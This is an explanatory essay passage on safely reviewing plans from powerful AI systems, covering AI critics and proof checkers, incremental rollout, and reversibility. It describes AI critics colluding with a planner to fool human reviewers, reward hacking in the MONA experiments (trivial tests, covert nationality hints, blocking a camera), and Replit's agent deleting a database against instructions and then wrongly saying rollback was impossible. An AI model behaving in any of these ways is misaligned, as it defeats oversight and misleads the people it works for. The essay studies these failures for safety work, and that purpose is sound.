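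Drexler's approach has much in common with guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, who uses the name davidad online, wrote in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that he still considers Safeguarded AI to be an architecture of this kind. The two differ in how they check: the critics in Drexler's approach can object to anything a language model can discuss, while a verifier only accepts or rejects a proof.

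Soares doubts that people can divide the work in this way. He expects either that the separate systems will lack the kind of intelligence hard problems need, or that one of them will have enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. In Drexler's scheme, that system would probably be the planner. Drexler answers that he assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence. He relies on them to check one another, so his scheme fails if they cooperate against the people they work for.

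### Would the critic side with the planner?

In item 34 of the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky predicts that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, partly because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. Item 35 applies this to checking. One system, whose secret goal is to make staples, designs nanomachines, and another, whose secret goal is to make paperclips, checks the design. The designer could commit itself to give half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve, even if the two systems have never exchanged a message.

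Yudkowsky also describes a version without this unusual kind of commitment. The design contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker, which is far more capable than people, would see the code and understand the designer's offer, but the human reviewers would see only that the checker had approved the design.

Drexler replies that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that people could easily arrange. Developers can build and train the systems differently, give each one task at a time, and leave them no private way to communicate. A conspiracy then has to include every critic, because a single honest report would expose it.

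His argument is strong if the critics really differ. If each of five critics had an independent 50% chance of colluding, all five would do so about 3% of the time. If they all came from the same developer and shared the same hidden aim, the chance could be close to 50%, however many there were. Cutting off communication between the systems would prevent ordinary plotting, but not the agreement in Yudkowsky's first version, which needs no messages.

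That version applies only to very capable systems. Yudkowsky says it excludes human-level intelligences, which cannot verify each other's commitments in this way. Both versions also assume the checker has goals about the world, so that a share of the universe is worth something to it. A critic like Bengio's Scientist AI, if anyone can build one, would have no such goals and so nothing to gain.

A committee can also limit a dishonest critic by acting only on objections that it can confirm, such as a rotted seal. The critic then cannot get a good fluid rejected by inventing faults, and can only fail to report real ones. The committee would be no worse off than without the critic, unless it took the lack of objections as evidence that the fluid was safe. It could check beforehand whether the critic withholds faults by planting known ones in old proposals and counting how many the critic reports,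 though a very capable critic might recognise the tests and report those faults while ignoring others.

A proof checker's kernel has no goals, so a designer cannot induce it to collude. Proofs are therefore most useful to a company that distrusts both its planner and its critics, even if the company can prove only a few of the things it wants to know.

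## Does carrying out a plan step by step make it safe?

A committee can use proofs and critics to judge a plan before anyone acts on it. It can also use incremental execution, which means carrying out the plan in small steps, watching what happens, and deciding after each step whether to go on. The refrigerant company might put its new fluid in ten refrigerators, then twenty, and keep doubling the number. At the twentieth step it would have about 5.2 million in use.

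People who favour this approach reject the assumption in Yudkowsky's argument that reviewers have to trace all of a plan's results beforehand. Before each step, the committee has to predict only the effects of doubling the number of refrigerators. It then finds out whether it was right, and can stop if it was wrong.

### Popper and Lindblom

The philosopher Karl Popper defended small steps in politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian" social engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time to deal with a specific problem, such as unemployment, and adjusts the change based on its results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that nobody could foresee all the effects of a large change, and that planners would end up improvising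 more as the change got larger. People also learn little from reforming many institutions at once, because they cannot tell which change caused which effect.

It can be hard to tell whether a programme is piecemeal engineering. In the 1940s Popper himself regarded the early Soviet programmes as piecemeal. The encyclopedia attributes this partly to his favourable view of the revolution, and adds that the wider world did not yet know the full horrors, including some 10 million deaths from the collectivisation of farms.

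In *The science of "muddling" through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) makes a related case about government offices. He imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could rank everything that matters, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy and work out which does best overall. Lindblom thought this would take a huge amount of enquiry and calculation. The official could instead aim mainly to keep prices level, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and try again if the results disappoint.

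According to *Incrementalism* (2015), a reappraisal, Lindblom's criticism of the calculating method has held up well. Hardly anyone now follows his alternative as a complete strategy, but its individual practices are common in many fields, often combined with the kind of optimisation he thought officials could not do.

A capable plan-only system would remove part of Lindblom's objection, since it could compare a million fluids where an official could compare five. But the committee would still be as limited as an official, and small steps are meant to suit the people who decide.

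### Twenty checks

Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and the committee has a 10% chance of noticing a problem after each. If the checks are independent, the chance of noticing at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If every check shares one blind spot, the chance stays at 10%. A committee that never thinks to test the rubber seals will miss them after the twentieth step just as it did after the first. Most real cases probably fall in between, and the table shows how much the chance depends on what makes up the 10%.

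| Why each check has a 10% chance of success | Chance that 20 checks reveal the problem |
|---|---|
| Every harmful plan gives the committee a fresh 10% chance at each step | 88% |
| One harmful plan in five has a problem that each check has an even chance of revealing, and the rest show nothing | 20% |
| One harmful plan in ten has an obvious problem, and the rest show nothing | 10% |

A committee that knows only its average success rate at a single check cannot tell which row applies to it. It can find out by testing itself with planted faults, as it would test an AI critic, and recording whether it misses the same kinds every time. In the bottom two rows, adding more checks of the same sort is nearly useless, but one check of a new sort, such as a visit from a rubber chemist, might help a great deal.

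Noticing a problem early also limits the damage. If the checks are independent, the committee has a 65% chance of noticing within ten steps, when at most 5,120 refrigerators contain the fluid, about a thousandth of the final number.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless plan, only 36% of harmless plans will survive all 20. If 1% of proposals are harmful, the harmful share of completed plans would fall to about 0.34%, but the company would be tempted to ignore alarms that stop so many harmless plans. Reviewers may also become less careful as the checks go on, as Anthropic's testers did when they refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

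### Steps that look harmless one at a time

The committee may compare each step only with the one before. Suppose it rejects any step that raises the rate of kitchen accidents by more than 5%. Twenty steps that each raise the rate by 4% would all pass, and the rate would more than double, since 1.04²⁰ is about 2.2. The committee can prevent this by also comparing each step with the starting point, as long as somebody measures accidents.

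Steps that combine into a new kind of harm are harder to guard against. To catch the harm from Wentworth's garage generator, or from Freon, the committee would have to consider the finished whole, which step-by-step review was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some plans do harm only at the end. A run of good results is evidence that a plan is harmless only if a harmful plan would probably have done worse:

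odds of harm after a good result = odds before × P(good result if harmful) / P(good result if harmless).

Suppose that 1% of plans are harmful, that harmless plans always give good results, and that harmful ones show a problem 10% of the time at each step. After 19 good results, the chance that the plan is harmful has fallen to about 0.14%. But if the harm comes only at the twentieth step, harmful and harmless plans give the same results for the first 19 steps, so the chance is still 1%. The committee would probably feel much safer by then without good reason.

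A planner that wanted to deceive its reviewers would choose a plan of this kind. The committee is in an even weaker position if it never sees the whole plan, as with Soares's imagined oracle, which gives one baffling step at a time. Reviewers who carry out a plan in steps should therefore still ask for the whole plan at the start, and look hardest at any step that differs in kind from the ones before it.

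### Collingridge's dilemma

Harm from one step may also appear only after later steps have been taken. If a fluid makes people ill after 18 months and the company doubles its sales every six months, eight times as many people will be using it when the first cases appear as when it went on sale. A company that had introduced Freon in 20 yearly steps would have finished 24 years before Molina and Rowland published their calculation that such chemicals could destroy ozone.

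David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". By then, the company will have built factories, repairers will have learned to handle the fluid, and other firms will have designed compressors around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, these people then have an interest in keeping the technology and obstruct attempts to control it.

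Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He recommended choosing technologies that leave room for mistakes. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, short building times and several alternatives kept alive at once. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling report that he wanted people to avoid decisions that they could not take incrementally. For the refrigerant company, this might mean making the fluid in small rented plants for the first few years and paying more per kilogram. (How far it could undo a step that it already regretted is a separate matter.)

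Following this advice makes problems discovered late less expensive to correct, but it doesn't help anyone discover them sooner. Large plants are often cheaper to run if nothing goes wrong, so a committee that follows Collingridge often pays more every year for flexibility it may never need. This seems worthwhile for a gas that will spread through the whole atmosphere, but less so for a new door handle design.

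Competition makes the delay harder to accept. Collingridge thought that rivalry between firms or countries leads people to consider fewer options and to be less critical of the one they are pursuing. If each of the 20 steps takes three months, the company needs five years, while a rival that skips the checks could sell the same fluid in one year. The company would then lose its market, and the rival's gas would reach the atmosphere anyway.

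Competitive pressure is even stronger for a pivotal act. If Yudkowsky is right about how soon rivals would catch up, an act spread over five years of careful steps might come too late. If he is wrong, or governments agree to wait together, there may be time for the checks. Drug companies accept years of trials partly because the law requires the same of their competitors.

### What makes a checkpoint informative

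Drug trials are the most developed form of step-by-step execution. In the United States, a company usually tests a new drug first on 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on 300 to 3,000. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third. Roughly 6% get through all three, so companies do stop trials even after spending a great deal on them.

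These checkpoints are informative partly because the researchers decide in advance what they will measure and what result would make them stop. In many large trials, a separate committee reviews the results as they come in, so the people who hope to sell the drug do not decide whether it looks safe enough to continue. The later phases usually include a control group. The refrigerant company would need one to tell whether ten fires in a year were unusual, and it could create one by giving half of the test kitchens the old fluid.

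The gap between steps also has to be longer than the time harm takes to appear. In March 2006, staff at a London hospital gave people an antibody called TGN1412 for the first time, injecting six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six had a violent immune reaction, and they later suffered organ failure, though all survived. The staff had given the last injection before they learned anything from the first. If they had waited a day after the first volunteer, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six.

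Software companies use a similar method called a staged or "canary" release. They send a new version to perhaps 1% of users, compare those users' crash rate with everyone else's, and extend the release if the two are close. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike instead sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once, and about 8.5 million crashed. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000. The crashes began immediately, so an hour's pause after that stage would have been enough to catch the fault. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages.

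A stage must also be large enough for rare faults to show up, just as the refrigerant company needed so many test refrigerators to rule out a rare fire. And a small stage can't reveal an effect that occurs only when nearly everyone takes part. For example, a program may run perfectly for 1% of users but overload its servers when the rest join.

Finally, the plan must not be able to distort the results used to judge it. Blood tests and crash reports are fairly safe from this, as long as the designer doesn't run the laboratory. But the early steps of a strategy to end a war might change what the ministry's own observers report.

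### Training on approval of each step

A system trained on results has an incentive to distort them. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for what it does, and the system may learn to earn high rewards in ways its developers would not want. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. The paper is named after the method the team developed at Google DeepMind, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

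Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for its effect on the sum of present and future rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward for the present step and r_T the reward for the last. A system trained in this way can gain by taking an odd step now that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA trains the system only on

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task without waiting to see what happens. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the system has no incentive to set up a trick whose payoff comes later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings.

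In the programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

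In the loan task, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

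The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and then used those hints to make its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. The model with ordinary training still hid nationality when the researchers once accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject, so the experiment does not show that the monitor caused the model to hide the information.

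The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera ended the game when it detected this. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the published data for one version of this experiment, the hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA.

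### What approval costs

A system trained on approval will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. The method can still improve somewhat on human skill. The researchers prove that if the overseer's approvals match the results an expert would go on to achieve, a perfectly trained system does at least as well as the expert.

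MONA's creators do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacks. They expect it to matter when developers can no longer do so. Even then, it would remove an incentive to hack without guaranteeing good behaviour.

MONA also does nothing about tricks that take only one step. A system trained on approval still gains by making a bad step look good, which limits how much MONA can help with plan-only systems. If the system writes a whole plan in one answer, the plan is a single step, and the committee is no better protected than before. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and that it could not do unacceptable damage by itself. They say this may be a severe restriction for a very capable system.

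The only follow-up experiment so far is small. The original grid experiment calculated its approvals from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which no real overseer would have. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced them with approvals from simple models that had learned to predict whether an action was likely to lead to good behaviour or to hacking. The best of these runs produced no hacking, but the agent did what its designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the original approvals. Heath mostly ran each setting once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

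### Feedback on process and on outcomes

Developers can reward a system for how it works (process) or for what results (outcomes). In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school mathematics problems. Models trained only on whether the final answer was right got about as many answers right as models trained on judgements of each step, and needed less human labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, either from people or from a model that imitated their feedback. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, and the team reduced this to 3.4%.

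Judging each step is not enough if the system also learns from later results. In the MONA experiments, models with ordinary training received the same feedback on every step as models trained with MONA, but still hacked because their training also passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to rewards based only on final results, which leave intermediate steps unconstrained, and lists MONA among the remedies.

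Approval can also depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary according to the decision that a separate, unchanging model made from it. Reward hacking returned because the model writing the summaries learned to influence the other model's decisions through tone. A committee could make the same mistake by approving a step only after seeing how well it turned out and then training the system on those approvals.

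People can still follow Popper's advice to learn from results, because they can use a result to decide whether to go on without rewarding the system for it. If half the test kitchens report headaches, the company should stop, however it trains the system. If none do, the company can go on to the next step. But it should be careful about training the system on the lack of complaints, since a system could earn that reward by recommending a fluid whose effects people don't connect with their refrigerators.

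The choice also depends on whether the system can influence the measurement. An independent laboratory can measure a fluid's boiling point, and the system's proposal can't change the result, so the company could safely train the system on such measurements and might discover fluids that no chemist would have approved in advance. The company would do better to rely on approval for anything the system can influence, such as customers' opinions or the committee's own reports.

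## Which steps of a plan can be undone?

Stopping a plan prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. If half the kitchens testing a refrigerant report headaches, the company can take its refrigerators back the same afternoon, but it cannot collect the gas that has leaked. A step is reversible if people can later restore the earlier state, or one as good, at acceptable cost. To apply this definition, a committee has to say what people would restore, how much that would cost and how soon they would have to act.

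| Step | What people could restore | Cost | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a gram of the fluid | Everything, by destroying the gram | Almost nothing | Before it escapes |
| Test it in ten refrigerators | The old refrigerators | Ten visits | Before anyone falls ill |
| Sell a million refrigerators | Most kitchens, but not the air outside | Perhaps more than the company earned | Before owners throw them away |
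| Let 1,000 tonnes leak | Nothing, except by waiting | The harm done in the meantime | Already past |

If all leaks stop, the amount of gas left in the air after t years is

M₀e^(−t/τ),

where M₀ is the amount at the start and τ is the gas's average lifetime in years. If the lifetime is two years, 99% of the gas is gone in about nine years. If it is 100 years, this takes about 460. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost 80 years after the Montreal Protocol. By then people will have restored the ozone layer, but not the health of those who got skin cancer while it was thin.

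### What an open choice is worth

Economists have a method for calculating how much people should pay to avoid committing too early. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for decisions about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar model the same year. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) describes a version in which people can build on a piece of land now or later. They cannot undo the building, and they do not yet know how much the wild land will be worth. If they expect to learn its value before the later decision, the case for building now is weaker, because they could not use that information once they had built.

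Suppose the refrigerant company would gain 10 from a harmless fluid and lose 50 from a harmful one, and the chance of harm is 10%. Launching the fluid now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

Now suppose a pilot costs 1, does no damage itself and always reveals harm. The company would launch the fluid only if the pilot found nothing, so the plan would be worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Knowing the answer in time raises the plan's value from 4 to 9, not counting the cost of the pilot. The difference of 5 is the option value, the most the company should pay for a perfect pilot.

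Real pilots miss things. If the pilot reveals harm with probability q, the plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 50 − 1 = 3 + 5q.

This is at least 4 only if q is at least 20%. A pilot that would catch only one in ten harmful fluids, as might have been the case with a short test of Freon, is not worth running here.

If the possible loss is 5,000 instead of 50, launching now is worth −491, so without a pilot the company should drop the fluid. The plan with a pilot is worth 8 − 500(1 − q), which is positive only if q, the chance that the pilot reveals the harm, is above 98.4%. A mediocre pilot can therefore be useful when the risk is a faulty refrigerator, but it is not enough to justify risking a catastrophe.

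The company could also make the launch easier to undo. If it could always notice harm in time and reverse everything at a cost of c, launching now would be worth 9 − 0.1c, which is better than the perfect pilot if c is less than 10.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate option value with a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year and resists several major virus diseases, so breeders might use it to develop cheaper corn. In their partly invented figures, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and about $0.8 billion from preserving it, yet the option value is $328 million. Developing the land now is justified only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preserving it by at least that much.

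Arrow and Fisher's model assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone builds, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*, so it does not fit every plan. A company that leaves a new fluid in a drawer may learn nothing about it, so uncertainty about the fluid is a reason to run a small trial rather than wait. Research outside the company did reveal Freon's harm, but only after 44 years.

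### Measuring lost options

Some researchers have tried to build a preference for reversible steps into AI agents. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's score at each step is

reward for the task − β × d,

where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much this matters. The agent may still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It should walk around a vase, since that costs only a little time.

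A simple choice for d would be 1 if the agent can no longer return to the baseline and 0 if it can. But then an agent that had broken one vase would pay no more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead define relative reachability as

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0),

where R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. (In another version, R also falls with the number of steps needed.) Take a room with three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. With all three whole, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach four, so d is 0.5. After it breaks two, d is 0.75, and after all three it is 0.875.

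The choice of baseline causes more trouble. An agent that compares the world with the world's starting state has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with the agent. In one test, in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had not acted.

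Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, including that action's delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three of their main tests. But they point out that an agent steering a car along a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the car would crash if the agent did nothing. The method also needs a perfect simulator and has to compare every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds.

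Later work by Alexander Turner and colleagues considered the goals an agent could achieve instead of the states it could reach, and penalised changes in its ability to pursue a set of arbitrary goals. In 2020 they tried this in larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where preserving the ability to pursue one random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Turner has since added a note to his original proposal calling its treatment of rewards as goals a misconception. He now thinks that rewards shape a network's internal workings without specifying what it will aim for. If he is right, an agent could learn to avoid breaking vases in training without learning to avoid irreversible steps in general.

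A committee could ask a plan-only system to calculate how many options each step would close off. It should check that the calculation counts the options open to humans, because R measures what the *agent* can reach. A very capable system might count a damaged ozone layer as reversible because it could design a repair that no human could carry out.

### Abortable plans

Yudkowsky proposed in *Abortable plans* (2016) that a plan should include a way to stop it partway and leave the world almost unchanged. In his example, an AI ordered to paint a car pink builds replicating nanomachines to do it. Its operators press a button that shuts the AI down, but the nanomachines keep working. If the plan were abortable, the AI would have designed the nanomachines so that an "abort" command at any moment made them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves.

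The refrigerant company could do something similar by charging a deposit on each refrigerator and, before the first sale, training repairers to recover the fluid and building a furnace to destroy it. It could then withdraw the product at any point, although it could not retrieve leaked gas.

An abort procedure is also part of the plan, so reviewers have to trust it or test it. If the planner wanted to deceive its operators, the abort procedure would be an obvious place to do it. The company can easily test the procedure on the ten refrigerators by recovering the fluid and measuring how much is missing. A test would be much harder with nanomachines, since a single one that failed to respond to the abort command could start the copying again.

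Yudkowsky's pivotal act is a special case because it would fail if anyone could easily reverse it. The people who ordered it might keep a way to abort it, but everyone else would then have to trust them to use it.

### Checkpoints, dry runs and rollback

Steps are easier to undo in software, because people can copy the whole state of a program and restore it later. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was testing an AI coding agent made by the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but according to Fortune (2025), it deleted the production database, which held the live records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY.

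The deletion was therefore reversible because someone had kept a history of the database, not because of anything the agent did. Lemkin did not take the agent's word that the records could not be restored. If he had, he might have spent weeks rebuilding what he could have restored at once.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development and production databases and add a "planning-only" mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can still affect that database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, take effect in production when the user publishes the program.

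Replit's *Data recovery* illustrates the three parts of the definition. A checkpoint rollback restores the user's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. Users restore production data by choosing an earlier point in time. One of the paid plans keeps seven days of history, so a user on that plan who notices lost records on the eighth day can't restore them this way.

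Other tools have similar limits. The checkpoints that Anthropic added to Claude Code in September 2025 restore files the agent edited directly, but not files it changed by running commands. Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes another case from the same month as Lemkin's, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

A dry run lets people see the result of a step before they take it, either by listing the changes or by running the step on a copy. Neon, which provides databases for Replit, describes a related feature for returning to an earlier checkpoint. When a user previews the checkpoint, the system creates a separate branch of the database as it stood then. Nothing the user does in the preview affects the live data, so they can check that the rollback works before doing it.

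None of these tools can take back anything that has left the system. If Lemkin's agent had emailed the 1,200 executives' details to a stranger, the rollback would have restored every record, but the stranger would still have had the email.

### Knowledge, organisms, skills and copies

After a document is published, its author can delete it but not what readers have learned. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The design for Wentworth's garage generator would spread the same way, except that its readers would want it for innocent reasons and would share it gladly.

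Releasing an organism can be impossible to undo, because it can keep spreading after nobody wants it. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads hardly touched the beetles, and there are now probably more than 200 million of them. Some releases can be stopped, though. American farmers got rid of the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, with the help of huge numbers of sterile flies. Sterile flies leave no descendants, so ending the programme ends its direct effects within weeks.

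People can sometimes recover lost skills, but doing so can be slow and expensive. American nuclear weapons contain a secret material called Fogbank, which a factory made until about 1989. When engineers needed more around 2000, most of the people who knew how to make it had left, and there were few records. Producing it again took years and cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned, even though the government badly wanted it. A company that lets an AI system design its fluids for twenty years might find it just as hard to go back to human chemists.

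Dependence can develop even when the system only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers drive this change. A check before launch that no single answer can do much harm therefore goes out of date as the system is used. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 designs are harmful and that review lets through a tenth of those. If the company checks every design, it approves ten harmful ones. If, after years of good results, it checks only one in ten and approves the rest unread, it approves about 91, even though the system is no worse than before.

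When others have copied a design, the company that created it can withdraw only its own products. Governments had banned the production of most CFCs worldwide by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The reversal depended on a treaty, a network of instruments that could detect the gas and a government able to close factories. None of these would help remove a design file that had been copied to a million computers.

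### Gradual disempowerment

Each step in the examples so far had a visible result that somebody might want to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many small changes, none of them alarming, could add up to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if no AI system seizes power or wants it.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, and the same might become true of every government if AI systems did most of the work.

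Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them, they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Competition adds to the problem, because a firm that requires human approval for each decision may lose to one that doesn't.

A step that one company can undo may become irreversible when every company takes it. One refrigerant company that dismisses its chemists can hire others later. If every company does so, universities stop training chemists, and soon there is nobody to hire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. By that test, a society that had handed most decisions to machines but could still take them back would not yet be permanently disempowered.

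*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. If those teams are more efficient but reflect the assistants' values more than those of their human members, important work could drift away from what people care about while people still seem to be doing it.

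*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, objects that people would still own the companies, the land and the machines. They would receive the income from AI work, and governments could tax it. The critic finds it plausible that most people would lose power to a few owners and officials, but doubts that everyone would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned. As a counterexample to the ownership argument, Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

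The same notes include an objection about reversibility. A gradual loss, unlike a sudden takeover, would give people time to understand the problem and act, with powerful AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that the process may weaken the means of correcting it, since a government with AI police could prevent the protests that now restrain it. The disagreement is partly about whether people will notice the loss while strikes and votes still work.

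Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes by writers over AI, and expects resistance to redirect or reverse the process in some countries. His examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works, since the Luddites lost and the machines stayed. He also describes lock-in, in which early choices become hard to change, as Collingridge warned. This supports the view of Kulveit and colleagues.

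People may also be able to lose control of AI systems without losing control of what matters to them, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework for this. A passenger has no control over the pilot but can still get home if the pilot is going there. This is some comfort to people who expect AI systems to share their aims, but it doesn't give them a way to recover if the aims turn out to differ.

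Reviewers of such changes face the baseline problem again. Comparing today with thirty years ago would reveal a slow drift, but it would also include changes that people chose and like. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. These would at least show the direction of change, but nobody knows the level at which the loss becomes permanent.

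### Who judges whether a step is reversible?

A committee cannot plan to undo an effect that it does not foresee. Restoring a complete database backup avoids this problem because it undoes every change inside the database, expected or not. The atmosphere cannot be restored this way, so the nearest equivalent for a new fluid is a sealed test house, where the company can destroy everything the fluid has touched. Reviewers then have to list what could get out of the house, and that list is usually much shorter than a list of everything the fluid could do.

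For steps outside any such boundary, reviewers can look for features that make undoing difficult whatever the harm turns out to be. They can ask whether the thing multiplies, whether it lasts, whether others can copy it and whether it weakens the people who would have to undo it. Freon would have failed the second test. But live-virus vaccines, durable plastics and nearly every scientific paper would also fail at least one, so a committee that refused every such step would block a lot of good. It could instead use the questions to decide which steps need the longest trials.

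An AI planner is a poor judge of which of its own steps can be undone. Replit's agent wrongly reported that a reversible deletion was permanent, and a system with hidden aims would have more reason to report that a permanent step was reversible. The company isn't neutral either, since it profits from the launch while other people breathe the gas. Before each expansion, a government could require the company to set aside the cost of a full recall and let an independent laboratory carry out a small one. The company would then bear the cost of being too optimistic about reversibility, though no deposit would cover harm on the scale of ozone depletion.
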